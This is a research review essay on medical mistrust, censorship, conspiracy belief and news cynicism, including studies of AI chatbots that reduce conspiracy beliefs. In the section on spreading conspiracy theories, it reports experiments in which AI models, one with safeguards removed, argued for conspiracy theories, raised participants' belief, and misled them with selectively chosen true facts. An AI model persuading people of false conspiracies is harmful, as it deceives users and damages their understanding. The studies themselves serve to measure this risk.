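Alsan and Wanamaker have less direct evidence that mistrust caused this. In a 1998 survey, Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee were more likely to doubt doctors' judgment and to suspect they would be denied treatment. The pattern remained after Alsan and Wanamaker controlled for general mistrust, so it appears specific to medicine. But the survey was taken 26 years after the disclosure, so it cannot show that mistrust rose when the news came out.

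### Challenges to the Tuskegee estimates

Aaron Carroll raised three objections in *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (The New York Times, 2016). The first was that Black women did not react as Black men did, although the two groups must have talked to each other about their fears. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that women already knew doctors from childbirth, so the news changed their opinion less. Carroll replied that a woman can have a baby in hospital and still mistrust doctors enough to avoid screening later.

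Carroll also pointed out that a circle around Tuskegee covers most of the Deep South, where Black men's health could have worsened for many other reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker had anticipated this, and found a similar link between distance and mortality when they looked only at the South. They also repeated their analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee. The results for Tuskegee were stronger than those for 92% to 98% of the other places, though at the lower figure, about one place in twelve would have produced a result at least as strong.

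Carroll's last objection was that Black men might have seen doctors less because hospitals and clinics turned them away. Alsan and Wanamaker argue that access was improving at the time, as hospitals desegregated and public insurance expanded. This makes it unlikely that access suddenly got worse for older Black men alone, though doctors could still have treated them badly once they arrived.

The 1.4-year estimate is disputed. In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024), the economist Robert Kaestner agrees that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made Black Americans mistrust doctors. But after re-examining the data, he concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and had no credible evidence that the disclosure increased Black men's mortality. The journal invited them to reply, according to Marginal Revolution's *Econ Journal Watch, new issue*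 (2024).

More recent evidence has a similar weakness. *Memory of Tuskegee impacted vaccine uptake among Black Americans in the South* (2024) describes a University of Georgia study in which Black people living closer to Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get vaccinated against Covid-19. This is consistent with a lasting effect of the Tuskegee syphilis study, but other local conditions might also explain it.

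Black Americans may also distrust doctors because of how doctors treat them now. Susan Reverby, a historian of the Tuskegee study, told Carroll that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. Another historian, Alice Dreger, said that African-Americans who distrust the health care system "don't have to look back 40 years" for reasons. If so, a campaign that only promised that nothing like Tuskegee could happen again would not address much of what worries patients.

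### Why responses differed between groups

In both Pakistan and the United States, distrust followed group lines, but probably for different reasons.

The Taliban were hostile to vaccines before the ruse and could reach their supporters through mosques, newspapers and illegal radio shows. The disclosure made their older claims more believable. In districts where few people listened to them, vaccination rates hardly changed. A real deception therefore divided people most where a group already had its own explanation and leaders who wanted to spread it.

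The news was more relevant to Black Americans than to white Americans. The Public Health Service had deceived Black men, so a Black man who read about it learned something about how doctors might treat him, while a white man had less reason to worry about his own doctor. They could have reached different conclusions even if neither was influenced by what others in his group thought. *Medical Mistrust*, a review of the research, describes such mistrust as "group-based" and notes that some researchers see it as a form of self-preservation.

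Alsan and Wanamaker's other results fit this explanation. Visits to doctors fell more among Black men with less education or income, who had more in common with the men in the study. But poorer men may also have had worse experiences with doctors, which could have made the news more convincing to them.

Distrust did not spread to all health professionals. After 1972, Black men nearer Tuskegee became slightly more likely to visit a dentist. The fall in visits to doctors also seemed smaller in states where a larger share of doctors were Black, but the difference could be due to chance.

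Some families have looked for doctors from their own group. *She's Always Made Sure That We Had Black Doctors*, a study of Black college women, takes its title from one family's efforts to find Black doctors, preferably women. This resembles in-group reliance, but a patient who doubts that white doctors have her interests at heart can choose a Black doctor without giving up expertise, because both have the same training. By contrast, a Pakistani parent who takes a sick child to a spiritualist instead of a doctor may give up a great deal of expertise.

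Avoiding doctors altogether is also risky for people whose distrust is warranted. *They don't care to study it*, a study of patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma and their caregivers, cites earlier findings that Black patients survive longer than white patients if they receive equitable care. Patients who stay away because care has often been unequal lose the chance of that longer survival.

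### Audiences who expected their media to mislead them

In both cases so far, people who lost trust in one source could turn to others. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party controlled nearly all sources. *Soviet Public Opinion and the Effectiveness of Party Ideological Work* (1983) describes a dense network of spoken, printed and broadcast communication that local party committees directed. A person who doubted the newspaper and went to a public meeting instead would hear from the same party.

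In 1953, Raymond Bauer and David Gleicher published a study of word of mouth in the Soviet Union, based on refugee interviews and questionnaires. They found that it was an important source of news. Peasants, who had less contact with the official media, largely used it as a substitute, while educated people used it to correct and supplement what they read in newspapers.

The educated refugees' habit was closer to careful checking than to cynicism, since they kept reading a source they distrusted and compared it with other sources. But rumours are hard to verify, and a friend who can keep a secret from the police may not be well informed. People may also have chosen to talk to friends who shared their opinions because it was safer.

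Refugees who had left the Soviet Union, or refused to return, probably distrusted its media more than people who stayed. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how people got around the official media than of how many did.

Word of mouth remained important in Soviet cities after television arrived. For local news, people relied on it about as often as on newspapers, while television led for national and international news. People may have turned to acquaintances mainly for things acquaintances could know about, such as a queue outside a shop rather than a war abroad.

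Research on more recent audiences has found similar mixtures of responses. The political communication researcher Joanna Szostek used diaries and interviews to study how people in southern Ukraine judged conflicting Russian and Ukrainian accounts of the war that began in 2014. Many thought the media on both sides were biased, but they didn't conclude that nothing was true. They compared the accounts with their own experience and with what people they knew had seen. This can work well for people who know someone near the front, but that person sees only a small part of the war.

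In Russia, Szostek found that students who distrusted state media and used a range of other sources could still repeat much of the state's account of Russia's relations with the West. Maxim Alyukov's focus groups with Russian television viewers also included people who suspected the news of bias but had no coherent alternative account. Distrusting a source doesn't remove what people have already learned from it, especially if they have forgotten where they heard it.

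Anton Shirikov's survey experiments in Russia fit the tribal hypothesis better. He found that state media gain the trust of government supporters by affirming what they already believe. Simonov and Rao similarly found that Russian news readers' own preferences help explain why they use state-controlled media (cited in Chen and Yang, 2018, *The Impact of Media Censorship*). But many of these readers had never lost trust in state media, so their behaviour shows how an unreliable source can keep its audience, not where people turn after they stop believing it.

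The interviews and focus groups involved few people, and some may have been guarded when talking to a stranger about politics. These studies can show that cynicism, reliance on acquaintances and comparison between sources occur together, but not how common each is.

### Giving people access to uncensored news

Chen and Yang ran a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing to test whether people who know their media are censored would read something else if they could. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* dates the experiment to 2015 to 2017. Unlike the other cases, the experiment used random assignment.

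Some students received free tools to get around China's internet censorship for 18 months, and others did not. A randomly chosen subset of those with the tools also received incentives to visit blocked Western news sites over four months. The researchers could see which foreign websites the students with the tools visited.

Free access alone made little difference. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked news sites. Price was not much of an obstacle even before the experiment. Similar tools cost at most $25 a month and some were free, yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought them.

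The students given incentives kept reading foreign news after the incentives ended, and they came to trust foreign outlets more. About 23% of those newly exposed to foreign news later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they would value uncensored news, and that fear of the government was probably not the main reason they had avoided it.

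Reading foreign news made the students more knowledgeable about events that the Chinese media had censored, more pessimistic about the economy, and more sceptical of the government. The median student with both access and encouragement moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile in a combined ranking of all students' knowledge, beliefs and attitudes.

The students who ignored the tools kept using sources they knew were restricted, which is not one of the five responses described at the start. Readers can know that the news leaves things out without knowing what is missing. According to Chen and Yang, Chinese citizens have some awareness of censorship and bias but can't fully correct for them.

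The experiment is less informative about what happens after a scandal. These students already knew about censorship, and no one had just exposed a newspaper they trusted as deceptive. A sudden change can have different effects. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts, who found that when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many people got tools to reach it and then visited other blocked websites for the first time. Their reason for getting the tools was unrelated to checking the news.

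News also spread little between students. If one student read foreign news sites and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulations, this effect was too small for the news to reach most students, even if many more had free access. If every student also received the same encouragement, enough would seek out the news for it to reach all students. Yang told the American Economic Association that advocates of free expression should think about demand for information as well as supply, and that people need to be told where to look.

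## From distrust to conspiracy belief

The CIA's sham vaccination campaign gave Pakistani parents some reason to fear that a vaccinator might be a spy. The Taliban supplied a further claim, that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Conspiracy belief requires accepting a claim like this as well as doubting a source, and distrust alone does not explain why people accept it.

### A model in two parts

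In 2020, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre proposed that people come to believe conspiracy theories in two stages. First, they stop trusting authoritative accounts, such as those of governments, scientists or the mainstream press. Pierre calls this epistemic mistrust. It ranges from ordinary scepticism to rejecting every authority, often comes from real mistreatment, and leads people to look for another explanation. Second, they come across misinformation, judge it in a biased way and come to believe a false story.

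A calculation with invented numbers shows why both stages matter. Suppose a bridge collapses and a resident considers five possible causes. The resident gives rust a 60% chance and the other four 10% each, including the possibility that the contractor secretly brought the bridge down to win the rebuilding work. An official inquiry blames rust, then a podcast blames the contractor. The resident thinks the podcast names the true cause 60% of the time, and that any source, when wrong, is equally likely to name each of the four wrong causes.

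| How often the resident thinks the inquiry names the true cause | Belief in rust after the inquiry | Belief in the contractor plot after the inquiry | Belief in the plot after the podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 20% (no better than guessing) | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Never | 0% | 25% | 67% |

Even a resident who is certain that the inquiry is wrong gives the contractor plot only a 25% chance, because three other explanations remain. To believe in the plot, the resident also has to trust the podcast. If the resident realises that the podcast is only guesswork, the figure stays at 25%. But the podcast has almost no effect on someone who trusts the inquiry.

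Stojanov and Halberstadt found a similar distinction when they developed a questionnaire in 2019. Some items measured scepticism, such as "some things are not as they seem", and others measured the belief that powerful people create hoaxes. Sceptical people were more likely to believe plausible stories of corruption, but only the items about hoaxes predicted belief in specific, implausible plots.

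Hearing a conspiracy theory is also not enough to make most people believe it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey from the week after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. Half of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged, but only 11% believed it. For the claim that Democratic operatives had planned the attack, 38% had heard it and 12% believed it.

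Party loyalty helps explain which conspiracy theories people accept. Pierre cites studies in which liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to believe general conspiracy theories, while belief in theories about politicians followed party lines. In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model, people overrate sources that share their bias, which could explain why distrustful Republicans and distrustful Democrats believe different theories. Relying on one's group and believing conspiracy theories would then be two parts of one process, in which distrust makes people want an explanation and their group provides it.

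Some people called conspiracy theorists may not have gone far beyond distrust. Wood and Douglas studied people who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks and found that these people put most of their effort into attacking that account and much less into defending a coherent alternative.

### Corruption and reasonable suspicion

If mistrust is the first stage, conspiracy theories should be more common where institutions deserve less trust. Comparisons between countries generally fit this prediction. *Multilevel analysis of COVID-19 vaccination intention* cites research that found more conspiracy theories in countries where people consider institutions untrustworthy or the public sector corrupt. *Belief in science-related conspiracy theories is not just a matter of knowledge* identifies a country's democratic quality as a protective factor.

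Some of this suspicion is probably justified. A bribe is a secret arrangement between powerful people at the public's expense, so someone who lives under corrupt officials has good reason to think hidden plots are more likely. The resident in the example first gave the contractor plot a 10% chance, which might be too low in a country where contractors routinely pay off inspectors.

Researchers can mistake such realism for conspiracy belief. Van Prooijen and Acker asked people about the building of Amsterdam's North–South metro line, including whether city councillors had taken money from construction companies. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* objects that this would be ordinary corruption, which people can reasonably suspect, and that believing in corruption is different from believing in conspiracy theories. If a questionnaire mixes the two, people in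 corrupt countries may seem more prone to conspiracy theories just because they know their governments are corrupt.

Corruption does not explain all the differences between countries. In a survey described in *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories and Misinformation About COVID-19*, average conspiracy belief was highest in the Philippines (5.83), the United States (5.19) and Hong Kong (5.03), and lowest in Canada (3.95) and New Zealand (3.86). International rankings usually rate Hong Kong and the United States as far less corrupt than the Philippines. The paper instead links high scores to polarized politics and media, although respondents in England, one of the countries with less polarized systems, scored well above those in the others.

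These explanations are hard to separate because free countries also tend to be less corrupt. *Free from conspiracies*, which links conspiracy belief to a lack of societal freedom, acknowledges this problem. It also warns that a pattern among countries may not hold among the people within them. Its third study therefore compared individuals and found that those who thought their society was freer believed less in conspiracies.

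### Whether distrust comes first

People who distrust the government may go looking for a plot, but hearing about a plot may also make people distrust the government. Repeated surveys of the same people can show which change comes first, but experiments give a clearer answer about cause, because something else, such as a bad experience with the police, could lead to both changes.

In another study for *Free from conspiracies*, the researchers changed how free participants thought their society was, and conspiracy beliefs changed accordingly. This supports Pierre's order, in which people's view of their institutions comes before conspiracy belief, though perceived freedom is not the same as trust.

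Conspiracy claims can also cause distrust. In 2015, the political scientists Einstein and Glick reported an experiment in which Americans read claims that officials had manipulated unemployment figures for political reasons. Reading the claims lowered their trust in government, including parts that had nothing to do with the figures.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues did roughly the reverse after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025. They had an AI system argue against participants' conspiracy theories about the killing, and trust in the official explanation rose by 5 points out of 100 compared with a control group. In a similar experiment after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump, it did not measurably rise, perhaps because there was hardly any official explanation yet.

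Distrust and conspiracy belief can reinforce each other. A survey taken at a single time cannot show how much of a person's distrust existed before they believed a conspiracy theory and how much the belief added.

### Losing control

Another explanation is that people believe in conspiracies because they cannot bear to feel helpless. In 2008, Whitson and Galinsky reported experiments in which they made some participants feel a lack of control, for instance by giving them feedback unrelated to their answers. These participants were more likely to see objects in pictures of random dots and to suspect a conspiracy behind ambiguous events. Whitson and Galinsky concluded that people who feel they lack control look for patterns and see some that are not there.

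A closely related hypothesis to the tribal one would be that, as sources get worse, people feel less in control of their lives and see more conspiracies, whether or not anyone they trust told them about one.

Later experiments have not supported the idea well. Van Elk and Lodder tried several ways of reducing people's sense of control and reported in 2018 that none made people see more illusory patterns. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Stojanov and Halberstadt found no overall evidence that threatening people's sense of control increased conspiracy belief. These results do not rule out an effect of lasting helplessness, because a few minutes in a laboratory may be too mild to imitate losing a job or living through a war. But the original experiments were just as mild, so they are now weak evidence for such an effect.

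### Tribalism in Hungary

Hungary might be a good place to look for both tribalism and conspiracy belief, because its politics are deeply divided and disinformation is widespread. *Political tribalism, polarization, and the motivated rejection of science* (Kreko, 2024) reports representative surveys from the election years 2018 and 2022. Kreko defines tribalism as authoritarian tendencies combined with a view of the world as a struggle between good and evil.

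In 2018, tribalism was higher among supporters of Fidesz, the governing party, than among opposition supporters. By 2022, opposition supporters had overtaken them. Tribal thinking was therefore not limited to the audience of one party's propaganda. But the surveys do not show that worse information caused the change, because opposition supporters had also faced four more years of Fidesz government and a tense campaign.

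Hungary's government accused the opposition of being against vaccines and later of warmongering. The war in Ukraine divided Hungarians far more than vaccines or Covid-19 did, and trust in science was not highly polarized. Even strongly tribal people do not seem to split over every subject that politicians try to use.

### "Do your own research"

People who distrust official accounts often urge others to do their own research. But people can approve of independent research without being ready to accept an unwelcome result. In 2023, Chinn and Hasell reported that Americans who thought more highly of doing their own research tended to hold more misperceptions about Covid-19 and to trust science less.

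This correlation does not show that research misled them. People who already distrusted scientists would like the idea of finding things out without them. The survey also asked about an attitude rather than how anyone searched. Whether searching online makes people's beliefs more accurate is a separate question.

The attitude could still make Pierre's second stage more likely. Someone who thinks of listening to a podcast as doing their own research may not notice that they are still relying on another person's word, and the new source may be less reliable than the old one.

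### Whether conspiracy belief has increased

If worse sources or falling trust led many people to conspiracy theories, belief in them should have risen. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* tests this with surveys that asked national samples the same questions at different times. The American data cover 46 conspiracy theories, some over half a century. A second study asked people in Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden about six theories in 2016 and again in 2018. Belief in some theories rose and belief in others fell, but there was no systematic increase.

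Tracking individual theories might miss a general rise in conspiracy belief, because an old theory could lose believers while a new one gains them. The researchers also tracked general conspiracy thinking among Americans from 2012 to 2021, and it did not systematically increase either.

This is strong evidence against the simple claim that distrust turns into conspiracy belief. Americans' trust in government and the press fell a great deal over those decades, apparently without a matching rise in belief in conspiracies. This is consistent with Pierre's model, because people who lose trust may stop at doubt. Conspiracy belief may also have become more visible, or more important to politicians, without becoming more common. The American surveys end in 2021, before AI chatbots were widely used.

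### Arguing with believers

If people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy a need for control or belonging, evidence should do little to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. A believer may know dozens of supposed facts about the Kennedy assassination, and a standard leaflet will not address most of them.

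American participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. An AI system, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis excluded those who rated it below 50. The rest had three rounds of conversation with the AI, which took about eight minutes. The AI argued against some participants' theories, using the evidence they had given, and discussed an unrelated topic with the others, such as whether cats are better than dogs. All knew they were talking to an AI.

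In the first experiment, confidence fell 16.8 points more among people whose theory the AI challenged than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. This was a drop of about 20% from their initial level of confidence, and it had not measurably faded after two months.

Most participants did not abandon their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group fell below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. People who said the theory was extremely important to them also became less convinced of it, but their belief changed less than other participants' did.

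The AI's effect on belief in real conspiracies suggests that it made people more discerning rather than generally sceptical, though the evidence comes from very few people. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments. Their belief did not fall significantly, and the effect on them clearly differed from the effect on everyone else. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the AI's conversations as true and the other as misleading.

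The results are relevant to both stages of Pierre's model. People who trusted institutions more were easier to persuade, so mistrust does seem to make conspiracy beliefs harder to correct. But even people with very little trust in AI became less confident in their beliefs after talking to one.

### Corrections to the record and later experiments

*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the 2024 paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They reported both problems to the journal themselves. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan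 Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Other experiments have found effects in the same direction, though often smaller. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people listened because they thought a machine was impartial. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no detectable difference.

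*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on beliefs in Covid-19 conspiracy theories, a subject that matters more to most people's lives than the Kennedy assassination. The table compares the effects as differences from a control group, except for Boissin and colleagues' experiment, where it shows changes from before the conversation to after it.

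| Experiment | Conspiracy theory | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Participant's choice | 16.8 |
| Costello and colleagues, second experiment | Participant's choice | 12.3 |
| Boissin and colleagues | Participant's choice | 10 |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Attempt on Trump | 7.0 |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | Killing of Kirk | 7.5 |
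| Ballot and colleagues, AI label | Covid-19 | 7.9 |
| Ballot and colleagues, human label | Covid-19 | 13.8 |

Unlike Boissin and colleagues, Ballot and colleagues found that the same chatbot worked much better when participants thought it was human. They had expected the opposite. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, which seemed to explain part of the difference. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, so those who remained may have been more trusting than the AI group. The excluded participants were similar to those who remained in initial beliefs, age and education.

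*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that participants who received a strong warning about the AI's bias found it less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general. Good arguments may therefore persuade fewer people once the source has a reputation for taking sides, even if its accuracy has not changed.

### Why the conversations work

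*Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that varied one feature at a time in conversations with an AI. Conspiracy belief still fell when the AI announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when it was brief, and when it offered facts without trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Participants who were generally more open to changing their minds were more affected.

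The method also worked soon after two crises, when little evidence was available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested it within 11 days of the attempt on Trump's life and within 8 days of Kirk's killing, and conspiracy belief fell by about 7 points each time. The AI lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a written list of the known facts did. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked people what would change their minds, and advised them to look for credible sources.

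It is less clear whether people carried this caution over to the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People whose earlier theory the AI had challenged had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no measurable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although general conspiracy belief was 3.3 points lower.

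Evidence can also change beliefs that are closely tied to a political group. In an experiment with 1,224 people, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had an AI talk to Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory (*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*). The conversations reduced the belief, and people who had disliked Jews came to view them somewhat more favourably. According to *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), accurate information also made Republicans more confident that the 2020 and 2024 elections had been free of widespread fraud.

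These findings count against the view that believers mainly want to belong or feel in control. They do not establish how the beliefs began, since someone could adopt a theory to fit in with friends and still give it up when the evidence is good enough. Most participants were Americans who take surveys for money, and the experiments did not include committed believers who would refuse to talk to a chatbot.

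### Using the same method to spread conspiracy theories

An AI that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might also talk them into one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI that was allowed to lie then argued either for or against it.

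The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Participants thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one that challenged these theories, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the one that promoted them.

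People who were unsure about a theory had not yet taken Pierre's second step, and a fluent source with many apparent facts could push them either way. They could not check those facts during the conversation. However, very large changes were more common when the source argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

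When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in a conspiracy theory by just 4.6 points when promoting it, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against it. The increase was small partly because the AI often ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

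Newer models differed widely when told to promote a conspiracy theory. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

Participants were more cautious about what they would say in public. After the AI argued against a theory, far fewer of them were willing to share a post supporting it. After it argued in favour, willingness to share such posts rose much less than it had fallen in the other group, even where private belief had shifted equally far in both groups.

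The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had the AI correct its false claims. Belief then dropped to 5.8 points below its starting level. But these participants heard the correction within minutes, from researchers who knew which claims were false. Someone who picks up a conspiracy theory from a chatbot at home may never get a correction.

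## General doubt and cynicism

In the United States, trust in government and the press fell for decades without a matching rise in conspiracy belief, so many people who lost trust must have responded in some other way. The simplest is to believe less of everything. This can be sensible if sources have got worse, but it can also turn into cynicism, which even a good source cannot overcome.

### From Arendt to "reality apathy"

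In her essay *Truth and Politics* (1967), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that when lies consistently replace facts, people become disoriented rather than convinced of the lies, because the difference between true and false no longer helps them make sense of the world.

In 2018, the technologist Aviv Ovadya made a similar prediction about the internet. He used the term "reality apathy" to describe people facing so much misinformation that they give up trying to work out what is true. Arendt was writing about organised political lying, but thousands of unconnected people posting fakes for money or fun could produce the apathy Ovadya described.

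Both predicted apathy as well as a fall in belief. Someone who believes fewer headlines than last year may still read carefully and accept a good correction, but an apathetic reader has stopped trying to work out what is true. Most experiments measure only whether people think particular headlines are accurate, so they detect doubt better than apathy.

### What makes people suspicious

According to truth-default theory, people normally accept what others tell them without asking whether it is true. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people question what they hear less than 10% of the time unless something prompts them to.

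People can begin to doubt information in general after they catch a source in a lie. A news report about how common lies have become can have the same effect, even if their own sources are as accurate as ever.

Asking people to rate a headline's accuracy may also make them suspicious. If so, participants in these experiments, including those in the control groups, are already warier than they would be at home. A warning might therefore have a larger effect on people reading the news at home.

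Tulin and colleagues cite research that links healthy scepticism to a desire for accuracy, and note that it may lead people to verify claims, for example by reading fact-checks. Cynics have no reason to read fact-checks because they presume that fact-checkers are lying too.

### Seeing more false news

In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) tested the effect of seeing more false news. In two online experiments, they asked 2,735 Americans to rate the accuracy of about 18 headlines each. Some people saw as few as 3 false headlines (17%) and others as many as 15 (83%).

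Altay and colleagues found that people who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. But they did not rate the headlines as less accurate, and they were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones. They did become overconfident in their ability to do this. An earlier version of the paper had "scepticism" in its title where the published version has "overconfidence", so the fall in trust is the safer result to rely on.

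A person can lose trust in "the news" without believing individual stories any less. Many people who tell pollsters they don't trust the news may therefore still believe most of the stories they read.

The overconfidence may also lead people who have just dismissed a long series of fakes to trust their own judgment of the next item instead of checking it.

A run of falsehoods can affect individual judgments, though. Lee et al. showed 499 people true and false health and science information, either in runs or in a balanced mix. After a run of false items, people were more likely to call later items false, but their judgments also became more accurate overall. Lee et al. describe this as adaptive vigilance.

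### Whether believing less is a mistake

If more of the news is false, people should start out expecting less of it to be true. Suppose a true headline sounds right to a reader 70% of the time and a false one 30% of the time (the numbers are invented). The chance that a headline is true then depends on whether it sounds right and on how much of the feed is true.

| Share of headlines in the feed that are true | Chance that one that sounds right is true | Chance that one that sounds wrong is true |
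|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 20% | 37% | 10% |

When 90% of headlines are true, even one that sounds wrong is probably true, so a reader who wants to be right as often as possible should believe them all. When only 20% are true, that reader should reject them all and would be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who judges headlines by how they sound.

A reader who rejects everything shows no discernment and may look like a cynic. To find out whether the reader is one, researchers would have to offer better evidence. Suppose the reader thinks a headline has a 20% chance of being true, and an outlet that is right 95% of the time then confirms it. A reader who weighs evidence should raise that estimate to 83%, whereas a cynic would stay at 20%.

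Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, found that people adapt to the feed they are in. Participants who saw mostly true headlines were more likely to mistake a false one for true, while those who saw mostly false headlines were more likely to mistake a true one for false. Both groups made fewer errors on the type of headline they saw more often.

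*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a large experiment and in a second one that paid people for accuracy. Errors on the rarer type of headline were also faster, which suggests people were relying on a quick first impression. In a computer model of their decisions, this impression worked like the starting expectation in the table.

It isn't clear why Altay and colleagues' participants did not adapt in the same way, since the most extreme feeds they saw were also mostly true or mostly false. But if people generally adapt as Orchinik describes, a reasonable habit can lead them both to believe false news and to doubt true news. For example, people who mostly read accurate news will sometimes believe a fake story because they rarely see one.

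The habit causes trouble when people move to a different environment. Orchinik found that the expectations people formed in one feed affected their judgments in the next. Someone who spends an evening reading mostly false posts may therefore doubt an accurate newspaper the next morning. They would adapt again if they kept reading the newspaper, but if they cancel their subscription, they won't find out that it is accurate.

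### Repeated falsehoods

Arendt and Ovadya expected a flood of lies to make people believe less. But psychologists have found that repeating a statement usually makes people believe it more, a pattern called the illusory truth effect. If this always happened, a flood of repeated lies would make people more gullible.

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that how much repetition increases belief in a statement depends on who repeats it. A source that usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes is more likely to repeat a true statement than a false one, so repetition is some evidence that the statement is true. If a source is no more likely to make true statements than false ones, repetition is not evidence either way. If the source tends to lie, repetition should count against the statement.

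In the first experiment, 4,966 people looked at 16 headlines over three rounds and said which they would like, comment on or share. Some people saw 12 true headlines and 4 false ones, while others saw the reverse. Everyone then rated how much they believed 18 headlines, 6 of which they had already seen. Repetition raised belief much less among people who had seen mostly false headlines.

A second experiment, with 2,484 people, used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. People's trust in the speaker was the best predictor of how much repetition raised their belief in the statements.

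Repeating a lie is less effective when people recognise that their information environment is unreliable, but a liar they trust can still benefit from repetition. If people trust their own side too much, as Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model predicts, the lies they hear most often may come from the sources they trust most.

### Common measures against misinformation

People also hear a lot about false news from those trying to fight it. Hoes and colleagues (2024, cited in Tulin and colleagues) tested whether this also makes people doubt true claims.

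Researchers recruited 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Each person in the treatment groups saw a mock Facebook page with two posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false claims on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers had invented the false claims so that nobody could have heard them before.

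Each measure had two versions, a common one and one that the researchers hoped would cause less doubt. The table shows the American results compared with a control group.

| What participants saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that emphasised who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-checks that emphasised the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change |
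| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| The same, adding that misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Four of the six versions reduced belief in true claims. Only the two kinds of fact-check clearly improved discernment. The tips about bias, which the researchers designed to avoid causing general doubt, seem to have raised some doubt about true claims without reducing belief in false ones.

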